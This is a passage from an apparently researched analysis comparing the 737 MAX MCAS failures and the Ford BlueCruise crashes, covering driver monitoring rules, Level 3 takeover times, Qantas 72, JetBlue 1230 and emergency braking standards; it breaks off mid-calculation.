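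The evidence that she was using the phone is strong but incomplete. Her phone records showed no call or text at the time of the crash, and neither the police nor the NTSB could examine the phone for other activity. Alcohol could also explain why a driver facing forwards did not react. The monitoring system was not designed to detect impairment or drowsiness. Ford has a separate feature for drowsiness, but it relies on irregular steering by the driver, so it cannot work while the car is steering itself.

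### Understanding the system and still not watching

The NTSB concludes that unfamiliarity with BlueCruise was not a factor in either crash. This is well supported for the San Antonio driver, who had bought his car new and driven it more than 11,000 miles, and who showed in conversation with Ford that he understood the system. It is not well supported for the Philadelphia driver, who told police that the car was in "auto drive". Investigators could not interview her or establish how much experience she had with the system.

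Ford designed the car's adaptive cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph, and both cars were going faster than that. Neither driver could have learned about this limit from the owner's manual, which warns only that cruise control is not a crash avoidance system.

The omission resembles Boeing's removal of MCAS from its manual, but it matters less to a driver who watches the road, as the manufacturer asks, because that driver will brake for a stopped car whether or not the cruise control would have. The 737 MAX pilots could not avoid trouble simply by paying attention. Still, a driver who has often felt the car slow for stopped traffic at 50 mph could reasonably, but wrongly, expect the same at 70, and would find nothing in the manual to correct that belief.

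On-road research suggests that this trust grows as the systems improve. In a 2025 study that the NTSB cites, Reagan and colleagues found that drivers spent considerably more time on other activities with a newer system, which could steer for longer without interruption, than with an earlier one from the same manufacturer. In another 2025 study, Mueller and colleagues found that drivers whose systems required hands on the wheel received a first warning for taking them off every 3.2 miles on average, or about every three minutes at motorway speed.

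Drivers' beliefs about their system also vary with the make of car. In a 2024 survey of owners of three manufacturers' systems, the share who were comfortable treating theirs as fully self-driving ranged from 12 to 52 percent by manufacturer. The more comfortable owners also reported doing more non-driving activities at the wheel.

The NTSB does not give the number of people in any of these studies, so it is hard to judge how precise the figures are. Studies of ordinary driving have a further problem because drivers choose when to switch a system on, and they may choose quiet stretches where they would have been less attentive anyway. This is less of a problem for the comparison between two generations of one manufacturer's system, since drivers were using automation in both cases.

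One possible response is to have the automation do slightly less and let the driver steer along with it, as some systems do. This keeps the driver more involved, although the car stays less exactly in the middle of the lane. It only works if drivers have their hands on the wheel, so hands-free systems can't use it.

### Training pilots and drivers

Airline pilots must qualify for each type of airliner they fly. They practise emergencies in a simulator and return for regular checks. The 737 MAX counted as the same type as the 737 NG, so pilots who already flew the NG only had to learn the differences. Boeing wanted to limit this to what the FAA calls Level B training, which pilots can complete on a computer without a simulator. A prominent new flight-control function might have put that at risk, so Boeing probably had a reason to keep MCAS inconspicuous.

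Boeing changed its position in January 2020 and recommended simulator training. Before pilots could fly the MAX again, the FAA required them to study the new software and then practise in a simulator. The exercises included an MCAS activation, a runaway stabilizer that they had to trim by hand, and a false angle-of-attack reading during take-off. This training addresses both of the pilots' problems, because they learn that MCAS exists and experience the confusing alerts where mistakes are harmless.

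Drivers receive almost no training comparable to that of pilots. Most passed their driving test in a different car, often many years earlier, and they can use a Level 2 system on the day they buy, rent or borrow a car that has one. A dealer may demonstrate the system, but otherwise drivers have to rely on the owner's manual.

Casner and Hutchins, two of the researchers who warned about partial automation in 2016, have since proposed a minimum standard for what drivers should know about the car, the driver and the task. They based it on what airlines had learned to teach pilots about automation.

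Drivers would learn what each function does, how it switches on and off (sometimes by itself), and how to tell which functions are active. They would also learn which sensors the functions need and what can block those sensors. For example, mud can disable a radar behind the grille, and a mattress on the roof can cover the camera that detects the lane lines.

The standard also asks drivers to learn that their attention fades within about 15 to 20 minutes of monitoring, and that people overestimate how well they can take over in an emergency. Drivers should also understand that the car cannot drive itself for any length of time, and decide before a journey when they will use the automation. Tiredness, for instance, is a reason to leave it off, because a tired driver needs more to do.

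Casner and Hutchins support the proposal with the history of airline safety. The US airline crash rate stayed roughly level while advanced autopilots spread through the fleet in the 1980s and early 1990s. It fell later, when airlines began teaching crews how people and automation work together. The timing suggests that the training helped, but airlines also installed better terrain-warning equipment in those years, so the decline cannot be attributed to training alone.

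Their standard would probably most help drivers who are mistaken about what their cars can do. In one survey they cite, 20 percent of drivers did not know whether their cars had certain functions. Even brief introductory advice has had lasting effects on how drivers view and use automation. It is less clear that knowledge keeps drivers' eyes on the road. Casner and Hutchins acknowledge that reminding drivers about the limits of their attention has a poor record. The San Antonio driver is a difficult case for any education programme, because he knew the system and it had alerted him twice in half a minute to look up.

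### Rules for driver monitoring

Carmakers rely on monitoring drivers partly because they cannot train everyone who might drive their cars. How well monitoring works depends on what the system counts as attention. Euro NCAP, a European organisation that publishes safety ratings for new cars, sets stricter criteria than those Ford's system met.

| | Ford's system in the two crashes | Euro NCAP's criteria |
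|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Alert after 5 seconds | Alert after 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | No alert | Detected when they total 10 seconds within 30 |
| Look at the road needed to reset the count | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Phone at the top of the steering wheel | Counts as looking at the road | The system must detect it |

These criteria come from a protocol dated October 2025, so it would be unfair to judge a 2022 car by them, but they show what is technically possible. The San Antonio driver's 14 to 20 seconds of looking away would have exceeded the 10-second limit, and none of his last three glances at the road would have reset the count. It is uncertain whether another warning would have changed his behaviour, since he had gone back to the screen after the previous two.

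The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and Consumer Reports, two US organisations that rate Level 2 systems, both rated Ford's BlueCruise favourably against its competitors. Weaker, earlier systems from several manufacturers judged attention only by whether the driver applied force to the steering wheel. Before a fatal Tesla crash in Florida in 2016, Autopilot was on for 37 minutes and detected the driver's hands for a total of 25 seconds.

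Since 2024, the European Union has required new car models to have a system that warns distracted drivers, and since July 2026 it has required one in all new cars. Since September 2024, United Nations Regulation No. 171 has applied to "driver control assistance systems", which correspond roughly to Level 2. These systems must check that the driver is engaged and give escalating warnings if not. Manufacturers must also describe them in a way that does not mislead drivers about what they can do. The United States does not take part in the agreement under which countries apply this regulation.

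The United States has no performance standard for driver monitoring. In 2020, the NTSB asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, to develop one with SAE International. NHTSA later told investigators that SAE had shown little interest but that NHTSA had the expertise to write a standard alone. NHTSA presented early research results in November 2025.

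The NTSB (2026) sent new recommendations to NHTSA, the Department of Transportation and Ford on 14 April 2026. It asked NHTSA to require all new Level 2 cars to have driver monitoring that adds up short glances away from the road, distinguishes looking at the road from looking at a phone held in front of it, and alerts drivers soon enough to minimize the time they look away. It also wants these cars to record more data and notify the manufacturer of serious crashes. Ford had learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks after it happened, from the driver's post on an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month after it happened, from the NTSB.

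The NTSB asked the Department of Transportation for general guidelines on Level 2 design, including maximum speeds. It asked Ford to make the same changes to its monitoring, to keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use, and to limit how far above the posted limit drivers can set the car's speed. It requested a reply within 90 days. The NTSB cannot compel any of the three to act, and its recommendations to Ford cover only new vehicles.

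## How quickly the human must take over

Even a pilot or driver who is watching the automation and understands it needs time to act. Boeing's safety assessment for MCAS allowed pilots about four seconds to respond. A Level 2 car may give its driver no warning. A Level 3 car built to United Nations rules normally keeps driving for at least ten seconds after it signals the driver to take over, then stops if the driver doesn't respond.

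### Four seconds in the certification of MCAS

Boeing had to rate how serious an unwanted MCAS command would be, which depended on how the pilot would respond. The NTSB lists four assumptions about this that Boeing took from FAA guidance and used for flight controls on all its models. Recorder data from the three flights with a faulty sensor show how well each assumption held.

| Boeing's assumption | What the three crews did |
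|---|---|
| Pilots readily recognise an unwanted command and can counter it with the normal controls, without a special procedure | All three crews trimmed against the first command, but only after it had run for its full nine or ten seconds |
| Countering it takes no exceptional skill or strength | The Ethiopian pilots pulled with an average force of 94 pounds for two and a half minutes |
| The pilot immediately trims away the extra force on the column | The captain of Lion Air 610 did so more than 20 times; his first officer and the Ethiopian captain trimmed back too little |
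| Trained crews carry out the emergency procedure they have memorised | The earlier Lion Air crew used the cutout switches after several commands and the Ethiopian crew after two; the crew of Lion Air 610 never used them |

None of these assumptions includes a time. The figure of four seconds appears in the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the findings of a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities. FAA guidance tells test pilots to wait before they respond to a simulated fault, often one second to recognise it and three more to react. The panel found that manufacturers seemed to treat this instruction for test pilots as a prediction about airline pilots. For MCAS, the calculation was:

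4 seconds × 0.27 degrees per second ≈ 1.1 degrees

A pilot could easily have coped with a stabilizer one degree out of place, but on all three flights the first command ran to completion and moved the stabilizer about 2.5 degrees before anyone trimmed against it.

The panel found no study that supported the FAA's times. The three-second figure goes back at least to 1968 guidance on autopilots, when crews watched an autopilot constantly because they did not trust it to work. A test pilot also knows which fault is coming and what to do about it, while an airline pilot on an ordinary flight expects no fault. The panel cites a 2013 study by Casner and two colleagues, in which working airline pilots took substantially longer than the guidance assumes, even when they expected the event. The guidance acknowledges that recognition times vary, but manufacturers have to justify their figure only if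 it is shorter than one second.

A second test used a similar shortcut. Boeing had to show that the aircraft remained controllable when out of trim, and it assumed the stabilizer had moved for three seconds at the speed of the pilots' electric trim, a total of 0.6 degrees. At MCAS's faster rate, three seconds would have produced 0.8 degrees. When the Ethiopian crew used the cutout switches, the stabilizer was 2.3 degrees from where MCAS had started moving it.

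### From reaction time to hazard rating

Boeing's "major" rating for an unwanted MCAS command depended on pilots responding this quickly. A failure with this rating may reduce the crew's control of the aircraft or add to their workload, but it should not endanger the flight.

The rating then determined how reliable the system had to be. By aviation convention, a major failure should usually happen no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours, and a catastrophic one no more than once in a billion. No single fault may cause a catastrophic failure. A function that relied on one angle-of-attack sensor could therefore pass if its failure was rated "major", but not if it was rated "catastrophic". In effect, the assumption that pilots would react quickly allowed Boeing to build a system that depended on their quick reaction if that sensor failed.

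Boeing checked the assumption in simulator tests, in which the pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column grow heavier and watched the nose drop. Boeing told the NTSB that it wanted to test the response to the movement, whatever the cause. The tests left out the other alerts, so the pilots had only one problem to diagnose. This made diagnosis, the step that mattered, easier than in the real event, because the tests measured how fast pilots react once they know what is wrong.

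Boeing also had contrary evidence, which it did not share with the FAA. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, a Boeing test pilot in 2012 took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS command in a simulator and judged the outcome catastrophic. The test used the early, high-speed version of MCAS, so the outcome does not apply directly to the version on the planes that crashed, but the reaction time probably does.

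### Were the crews at fault?

Investigators and pilots still disagree about how much the crews contributed to the crashes. They disagree most about Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, because its crew flew four months after the Lion Air crash had made the problem public.

Ethiopia's final report names MCAS's repeated nose-down commands as the probable cause. In its comments on that report, the NTSB agreed that MCAS was part of the probable cause but disputed the claim that it had made the aircraft unrecoverable. It argued that the crew could have recovered by following the procedures in place at the time, and it wanted the probable cause to include their inadequate use of electric trim and their management of engine thrust. It also faulted the airline for not preparing its pilots. The BEA made similar criticisms and added that the crew had not carried out the unreliable airspeed checklist before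 MCAS activated.

Good evidence supports this view. The crew let the speed build, which made the trim wheel harder to turn. They later switched the electric trim back on, although the FAA had told pilots in an emergency directive on 7 November 2018 to leave the switches in cutout for the rest of the flight. The earlier Lion Air crew landed safely without such a directive. The writer and pilot William Langewiesche argued in the New York Times Magazine in 2019 that poor airmanship had done more than MCAS to bring down both aircraft.

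Other evidence suggests it may have been unreasonable to expect the crew to work out what to do in the time they had. Under the emergency directive, pilots could trim the aircraft before using the cutout switches, but they were not required to. The Ethiopian crew used the switches promptly, but without first trimming fully. The Joint Authorities Technical Review later recommended that the procedure put more emphasis on trimming first, and that the FAA consider what happens if a crew gets the order wrong. Chesley Sullenberger, the captain who landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009, told Congress that he had tried the accident scenario in a simulator and, even knowing what was coming, could see how a crew might run out of time and height.

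Much of the argument confuses whether a well-trained crew could have saved the aircraft with whether Boeing should have relied on every crew to do so. A well-trained crew probably could have, at least until the last minutes. But an assumption about pilots has to hold for nearly all of them, including tired or inexperienced ones, so the crews' mistakes count against the design. On this reading, the NTSB's two positions are consistent. In 2019 it criticised Boeing's assumptions, noting that designers should limit the consequences of human error, and it later criticised a report that left out the human error.

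### Warnings in Level 2 and Level 3 cars

A Level 2 driver is in some ways worse off than the pilots were. The car may warn of a problem it detects, but the definition of Level 2 does not require it to detect one. In the two BlueCruise crashes of 2024, the alerts were about the drivers' inattention, and the stopped car ahead did not trigger a takeover request in either crash.

A Level 2 driver therefore has, at most, the time between the hazard becoming visible and the impact. A driver who is looking away when the hazard appears has less.

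At Level 3, the driver may look away, so the car has to say when to look back. The main international rules are in the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers automated lane keeping on motorways and similar roads at up to 130 km/h. It calls the request to intervene a "transition demand". The sequence runs as follows:

1. The system finds that it cannot continue. If it knows about the reason in advance, such as a motorway exit, it must ask early enough for the car to stop before getting there. If the reason is a surprise, such as roadworks or missing lane markings, it must ask as soon as it detects the problem.
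2. The car shows a visual signal and adds a sound or a vibration. It also shuts off films, email and anything else unrelated to driving on its built-in screens.
3. The system keeps driving. It may slow down, but it should not stop unless the traffic requires it.
4. After four seconds at the latest, the warning becomes stronger and includes something the driver can feel.
5. The driver takes over by steering, or by braking or accelerating with a hand on the wheel. If the driver only takes hold of the wheel, the system must first confirm that he or she is attentive, for example by checking that the driver's eyes are on the road.
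6. If nobody responds, the car begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", no earlier than ten seconds after the request. It turns on its hazard lights and brakes to a standstill, normally at no more than 4 metres per second squared, which is firm but well short of an emergency stop.
7. The system switches itself off once the car has stopped. The driver cannot use it again until the car has been restarted.

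The car stops in the safest place it can reach, which may be its own lane. Systems that work above 60 km/h must be able to change lanes during the manoeuvre, so they can reach a hard shoulder.

The car must give the driver at least ten seconds to take over before it starts to stop, but a danger can arise sooner. The system is supposed to handle emergencies in the meantime, so it must brake or swerve by itself if a collision is imminent. It must also be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle at any speed at which it operates. Ford did not expect its own system to do this in the BlueCruise crashes.

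The regulation also requires the car to check that the driver is available to take over. The car requests a takeover if the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second. It must also have detected at least two signs that the driver is awake and available, such as blinking or deliberate head movements, within the last 30 seconds. Otherwise it gives a warning, followed within 15 seconds by a request to take over. A driver who fell asleep could therefore travel for about 55 seconds (30 + 15 + 10) before the car began to stop.

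Under another rule, when a Level 3 system switches off, the car must not automatically enter another mode that keeps steering or controlling the speed. The driver gets the whole task back and does not have to work out which part the car is still doing. On the 737 MAX, by contrast, disconnecting the autopilot allowed MCAS to act.

### Distances and times

At 130 km/h, a car covers 36.1 metres every second. The table compares the distance it travels with the movement of the stabilizer during a single MCAS command.

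| Time | Car at 60 km/h | Car at 130 km/h | Original MCAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 50 m | 108 m | 0.8 degrees |
| 4 seconds | 67 m | 144 m | 1.1 degrees, the amount assumed in certification |
| 10 seconds | 167 m | 361 m | 2.5 degrees, a full command |
| 15 seconds | 250 m | 542 m | 2.5 degrees, followed by the five-second pause |

If nobody responds to a Level 3 request at 130 km/h, the car travels 361 metres before it begins to stop. Braking at 4 metres per second squared then takes another nine seconds and 163 metres:

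36.1² ÷ (2 × 4) ≈ 163

The total is just over half a kilometre. At 60 km/h it is about 200 metres.

By these figures, MCAS was slow. A full command lasted as long as a Level 3 driver is given to put down a phone and take the wheel, and the pause that followed gave the pilot five more seconds. The pilots were losing height and elevator control, but they could recover some of what they had lost by trimming, and there was no obstacle a fixed distance ahead.

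The Level 3 driver has a different advantage. The takeover request makes clear that there is a problem and what to do about it, and the right action is the same every time. The 737 MAX pilots had to recognize that the trim was the problem while several other warnings distracted them, and then choose a procedure. Four seconds might have been plenty for a pilot who had received an equally clear message.

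### How long drivers take

Most takeover experiments put people in a driving simulator, give them something else to do and time their response to a request to take over. The largest summary, *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), combined 129 studies and found an average of about 2.7 seconds. The averages for individual test conditions ranged from 0.7 seconds to almost 20. Drivers responded faster when the situation was urgent, when the request included a sound or vibration, and when they had already done a takeover in the same experiment. They were slower when holding a phone or tablet.

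The average is close to the three seconds in the FAA's guidance and has a similar weakness. Many of the experiments gave drivers only a few seconds before a collision, so they measured how fast people can act under pressure, often with some practice. For *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 drivers to take over on a simulated motorway with no emergency, and the times ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds. The median was 4.6 seconds for drivers with nothing else to do and 6.1 seconds for drivers who had been reading. Ten seconds would have been enough for most of them, but not all.

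These times measure when a driver touches the wheel or pedals, which can happen well before the driver understands the traffic. In *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (2017), Lu, Coster and de Winter showed 34 people animated clips of a three-lane road, lasting between 1 and 20 seconds, and asked them to reconstruct the scene from above. People placed the other cars more accurately as the clips got longer, until the clips reached 7 to 12 seconds. Their estimates of the cars' speeds were still improving at 20 seconds.

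On these figures, a driver who takes the wheel after three seconds at 130 km/h has travelled 108 metres and may have only a rough idea of what is around the car. After ten seconds, the driver probably knows where the other cars are but could still misjudge how quickly one is approaching from behind. This matters little for staying in lane but much more for changing lanes around a crash. Drivers on real roads could take longer than these laboratory participants, who were looking at the road from the first frame and did not have to put anything down.

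All three studies predate the first Level 3 cars on sale, so they cannot show how owners respond after months of uneventful use. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers responded faster with practice, which suggests that drivers who rarely receive a takeover request will respond more slowly than people who get several in an hour.

### When safety does not depend on a prompt response

After the crashes, the FAA required that after any foreseeable failure of the stabilizer system, safe flight must not depend on how quickly the crew performs an emergency procedure. The redesigned aircraft meets this requirement through the limits on MCAS and the monitor across the two flight control computers.

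The pilots still have to fly the aircraft by hand, deal with the alerts and complete the checklists, and they can still crash if they do none of it. But if they take a minute to understand the fault, the aircraft should now remain flyable during that time.

MCAS is closest to SAE Level 4, where the system performs its own fallback and nobody has to respond in time, but the two are alike only in timing. After a failure, a Level 4 car keeps driving until it can stop safely, whereas MCAS switches itself off, which is safe only because a pilot is already flying.

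Level 3 formally relies on the user for fallback. The minimum risk manoeuvre in the United Nations regulation reduces that reliance, since the car should still stop and turn on its hazard lights if the driver never responds. But the regulation makes an exception for severe failures, such as the loss of an essential control unit or of the brakes. The car may then begin stopping immediately and may be unable to meet the other requirements, though it must still try to return control safely. In those rare cases, safety could depend on how quickly the driver responds. The FAA addressed a similar reliance on a quick pilot response in the 737 MAX with a new monitor, even though the computer fault that prompted it was also extremely unlikely.

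### Level 3 on the market

Few drivers have received a Level 3 takeover request, and in 2026 the two German manufacturers that had offered the technology withdrew it from new models. BMW introduced Personal Pilot L3 in March 2024 as a €6,000 option for motorway traffic at up to 60 km/h, then dropped it from the revised 7 Series. According to heise's *Autonomous Driving*, BMW cited limited benefit to customers and a lack of demand. Mercedes had already removed Drive Pilot, which worked at up to 95 km/h, from the revised S-Class for lack of interest.

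Cost also played a part. electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* cites the expensive lidar sensors, which measure distance with lasers, and the few situations in which drivers could use the system. The withdrawals do not show whether the handover is safe. Neither company said that drivers had failed to take over when asked, but few people bought the feature and it worked mainly in slow traffic, so it has had little chance to fail.

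Both companies now concentrate on advanced Level 2 systems. BMW's replacement is expected to cost about €1,450 and lets drivers take their hands off the wheel at up to 130 km/h, as long as they keep watching the road. It is cheaper than the earlier system and works at more than twice the speed, but it doesn't guarantee any notice before the driver must take over. The earlier system gave at least ten seconds' notice at 60 km/h. DeMattia reports in *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027* that Mercedes will bring a supervised hands-free system to some US highways in spring 2027, with a top speed of 85 mph.

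Other manufacturers are moving towards Level 3. Lambert (2026), in *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*, reports that Volkswagen received a permit to test it in Hefei, China. Carscoops' *Volkswagen's Level 3 Debuts On Two Cars The West Will Never See* reports that the company plans to put the technology in customers' cars in China in the second half of 2027.

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems, which go beyond Level 3. Regulation 157 sets fixed takeover times. The new rules rely more on the manufacturer's documented case that its system is safe and on monitoring cars in use, according to the meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026).

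General Motors plans an "eyes-off" system for highways, starting with the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ. Press reports have called it Level 3, but Sterling Anderson, the company's chief product officer, rejects the label. In *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*, Walford (2026) reports Anderson's argument that the SAE levels look like a continuous scale but hide a gap between systems that need a ready human and systems that do not. Anderson says GM will go straight to a system that does not. If it succeeds, the car will not need a prompt human response, which is much the same standard that the FAA set for the 737 MAX. But earlier reports said that a human would still have to take over for exit ramps, and how much notice the driver gets there will show whether the system needs a ready human.

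## How the systems fail

An automated system can act when it should not (a wrong action) or fail to act when it should (a missed action). MCAS is a typical example of a wrong action, because it pushed the nose down on aircraft that were climbing normally. A typical missed action is a Level 2 car hitting a stopped vehicle without braking, as in the two BlueCruise crashes.

Pilots can feel and see when automation takes a wrong action, but they have to stop the system and then undo what it did. When a driver assistance system fails to act, the driver has nothing to undo, but the car carries on smoothly and the only sign of trouble is on the road ahead.

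Designers can often reduce unneeded interventions only by accepting more failures to intervene, and vice versa. The redesigned MCAS shuts itself off when its sensors disagree, so it may be unavailable in a steep turn, but the aircraft flies safely without it. The choice is harder for a car's emergency braking, because people can die if it brakes needlessly or if it fails to brake.

### Qantas flight 72

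The original MCAS relied on one sensor, but adding more does not always prevent a system from acting on false data. The Airbus A330 has three angle-of-attack sensors, each feeding its own data unit, and the flight control computers compare all three. On 7 October 2008, an A330 flying from Singapore to Perth as Qantas flight 72 still pitched down in response to false data. The main account is the final report of the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), *In-flight upset* (2011).

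The aircraft was cruising at 37,000 feet with 315 people on board when one of its three data units began sending intermittent false values, or spikes. The other two kept working normally. The autopilot disconnected, and the crew received a stream of warnings, most of them false.

The computers handled the angle of attack as follows:

1. They compared the values from the three units.
2. If all three agreed, they used the average of the first and second.
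3. If the first or second differed markedly from the others, they ignored the current readings and used a remembered value for 1.2 seconds.
4. They then went back to the current readings.

This worked for a single spike, which ended before the 1.2 seconds ran out. But if a second spike arrived 1.2 seconds after the first, it coincided with step 4 and the computers accepted it. That happened two minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and the computers pushed the nose down as if the wing were close to a stall.

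The command lasted less than two seconds. According to the ATSB's preliminary report, *In-flight upset 154 km west of Learmonth, WA* (2008), the nose dropped to 8.4 degrees below the horizon and the aircraft lost 650 feet. The recorder showed a vertical load of −0.8 g, so anyone without a seat belt fell towards the ceiling almost as fast as they would normally fall to the floor.

The captain, Kevin Sullivan, could not counter the command while it lasted. He told AIN (2017), an aviation news service, that he pulled the sidestick almost to its stop but nothing happened. The aircraft then began to respond, and he climbed back to 37,000 feet. Less than three minutes later it pitched down again, by 3.5 degrees, and again his first pull had no effect. The crew diverted to Learmonth, in Western Australia, and landed 50 minutes after the first upset.

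At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were injured, 12 of them seriously. At least 60 passengers had been sitting with their seat belts unfastened.

The ATSB concluded that the data unit had probably attached the label for one measurement to the value of another, so the computers could receive an unrelated number as an angle of attack. It considered several possible triggers, including a high-energy particle striking a chip, but had too little evidence to identify the cause.

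Airbus first told crews how to switch off a faulty unit, then changed the software. The new version still averages the first two angles but no longer uses the 1.2-second memory. It also checks each source for inconsistent or oscillating values and rejects a bad source for the rest of the flight. Qantas's A330s had an interim version by November 2009, according to the ATSB (2011).

Redundant sensors make it less likely that one false reading will cause a wrong action, but the computers still need a rule for handling disagreement between sensors, and every computer may use the same one. The majority of the sensors can also be wrong. In November 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on a Lufthansa A321 froze in position after take-off from Bilbao. The computers rejected the third, which was correct, and lowered the nose. The aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the crew stopped the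 descent.

### JetBlue flight 1230

In a more recent case of wrong action, the nose of a JetBlue Airbus A320 dropped on 30 October 2025 while the autopilot was on. The plane was flying from Cancún to Newark at 35,000 feet, in smooth air and clear weather. It lost only about 100 feet, but 18 passengers and four flight attendants had minor injuries, according to the NTSB record reproduced by NTSB Reports (2025), an independent archive. The crew diverted to Tampa.

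The automation caused the upset. The French BEA's investigation report, *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, gives its duration as four to five seconds, after which the autopilot corrected the descent.

The suspected cause was the elevator and aileron computers (ELACs). The A320 has two, which control the elevators and the ailerons, the wing surfaces that roll the aircraft. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* quotes a JetBlue service report that, based on flight recorder data, identified the second ELAC as the cause. JetBlue replaced that computer.

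On 28 November, Airbus told airlines to replace a recent software version, L104, with the previous one, L103+, on certain aircraft before their next flight. Airbus' *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025) warned that the fault could in the worst case move the elevators enough to overload the aircraft's structure. European and US regulators made the change compulsory the same day.

Airbus (2025) reported that about 6,000 aircraft worldwide were potentially affected and that fewer than 100 still needed the fix by 1 December. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) covers 2,007 aircraft in the United States, of which about 550 had a configuration that might need the fix.

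On 8 July 2026, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) replaced its emergency order with *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134*. The directive keeps the ban on L104 in the affected aircraft, defines the affected computers more clearly and lets airlines install approved versions other than L103+. EASA still describes the computer malfunction only as a "possible contributing factor".

#### What caused it

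The NTSB is still investigating and has not determined a probable cause. In its first public explanation, a statement of 28 November, Airbus said that intense solar radiation may corrupt data the flight controls need (Airbus, 2025). A high-energy particle can flip a single bit in a chip from 0 to 1 or back, which engineers call a single event upset.

Radiation specialists Keith Ryden and Clive Dyer found this puzzling because radiation at that altitude was normal on the day, as they noted in the University of Surrey's *Expert comment* (2025). A large increase came nearly two weeks later, on 11 November. Dyer suggested to Space.com, in *Struck by a cosmic ray*, that the particle came from a distant exploding star. The source affects how such events can be predicted, because cosmic rays, unlike solar storms, arrive all the time.

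Neither kind of particle would explain why the software let one flipped bit move the elevators. Daniels (2026) explains in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* that usually several channels do the same calculation and outvote a corrupted one, or the software keeps three copies of each critical value and corrects any copy that differs from the other two. Daniels, an engineer who has written such software, suspects that L104 added a function that the other channels did not check, but calls this a guess.

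| Claim | Standing |
|---|---|
| The nose dropped in smooth air with the autopilot on, and 22 people had minor injuries | Established |
| The second ELAC was faulty | JetBlue's finding from recorder data |
| The drop came as one ELAC took over from the other | Likely, according to the early notification |
| The design of the ELAC software contributed | Possible, according to Airbus's preliminary assessment |
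| Solar radiation corrupted the data | Suspected by Airbus, doubted by Ryden and Dyer |
| A cosmic ray corrupted the data | Suggested by Dyer |

Removing L104 was reasonable even without a confirmed cause, because the older software had a long record and the change took about three hours of work per aircraft. But the speed of the fix doesn't show that Airbus has identified the cause correctly.

### Unwarranted braking and steering

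The closest counterpart in cars is what drivers call phantom braking, when a car brakes for a hazard that does not exist. Emergency braking and adaptive cruise control can both cause it, including when the cruise control is part of a Level 2 system.

In February 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation into about 416,000 Teslas after receiving 354 complaints in nine months about sudden braking at motorway speeds. None of the complaints reported a crash. In April 2024, NHTSA expanded a similar investigation of Honda's emergency braking to nearly three million cars. The vehicle counts include all cars with the equipment under investigation, whether or not they braked wrongly.

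Tesla's October 2021 recall of 11,704 cars is closer to MCAS, because the manufacturer identified the fault. The recall followed an update to Tesla's driver assistance software. A communication error between two chips made the software misjudge the speed of other vehicles, which could trigger false collision warnings or emergency braking. Tesla corrected the error with another update within days.

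Steering errors appear less often in the public record but can be worse. In March 2018, Tesla's Autopilot steered a car out of its lane in Mountain View, California, into the area between the motorway and an exit ramp. The car accelerated and hit the end of a barrier at about 71 mph, killing the driver, who had probably been distracted by a game on his phone. As on the MCAS flights, the automation turned a vehicle from a safe path towards danger. But the driver could have overridden Autopilot by turning the wheel, and he did not.

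No reliable count exists of how often Level 2 systems act wrongly or fail to act when they should. Manufacturers must report certain crashes to NHTSA if a Level 2 system was in use within the 30 seconds before the crash. The NTSB found that Tesla had reported 2,439 of these by December 2025, about 85 percent of the total, while nine other manufacturers had each reported fewer than ten. The difference is partly because Tesla's cars send crash data automatically, so Tesla learns of more crashes than other manufacturers do. The totals also do not separate wrong actions from missed ones.

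### Why emergency braking misses stopped cars

Data from the Ford in the Philadelphia crash partly show how its emergency braking missed the car ahead. The camera system never detected a threat. The system that combines camera and radar data detected the stopped Hyundai 0.4 seconds before impact, when the Ford was about 13 metres away, but had low confidence that it was a hazard. It requested a warning in the last 0.2 seconds and never requested braking.

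The NTSB thinks the late detection probably came from the radar alone. Radar is good at measuring the speed of a moving object but poor at distinguishing a stopped car from a bridge or another fixed object beside or above the road, because they all approach at the speed of the moving car. Manufacturers may therefore delay or prevent braking unless the camera confirms what the radar has found. The camera captures less detail at night, and at high speed it has to recognise the stopped car from farther away.

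A hypothetical example shows why they are so cautious. Suppose a car passes 10,000 fixed objects a year that its radar could mistake for a stopped vehicle, and encounters a real stopped vehicle that requires emergency braking once in ten years. If the system misjudges one fixed object in 10,000, it will brake unnecessarily about ten times for every time braking is needed.

Official tests gave manufacturers little reason to solve the problem at motorway speeds. When Ford built these cars, the US government's rating programme tested emergency braking with the car approaching a stopped vehicle at up to 25 mph, and Euro NCAP tested it at up to about 50 mph. The Ford did well in both programmes, but it was travelling at more than 70 mph in each crash.

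A new US standard, FMVSS 127, covers higher speeds. Most new cars and other light vehicles must comply by September 2029.

| Situation | What emergency braking must do |
|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead, including a stopped one, at up to 62 mph | Avoid the collision completely |
| Vehicle ahead, at 62 to 90 mph | Brake, with no required reduction in speed |
| Pedestrian ahead, at up to about 45 mph | Avoid the collision completely |

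These requirements also apply in the dark with low-beam headlights. The standard also tests for wrong actions. The car must not brake hard for a steel plate in the road or a gap between two parked cars.

At the speeds of the BlueCruise crashes, the Ford would have had to brake but not to avoid the collision. The benefit depends on when braking starts. The NTSB calculated that a car at 62 mph needs about 146 feet to stop. If a car at 74 mph begins braking at the same distance, the speed left at impact is roughly:

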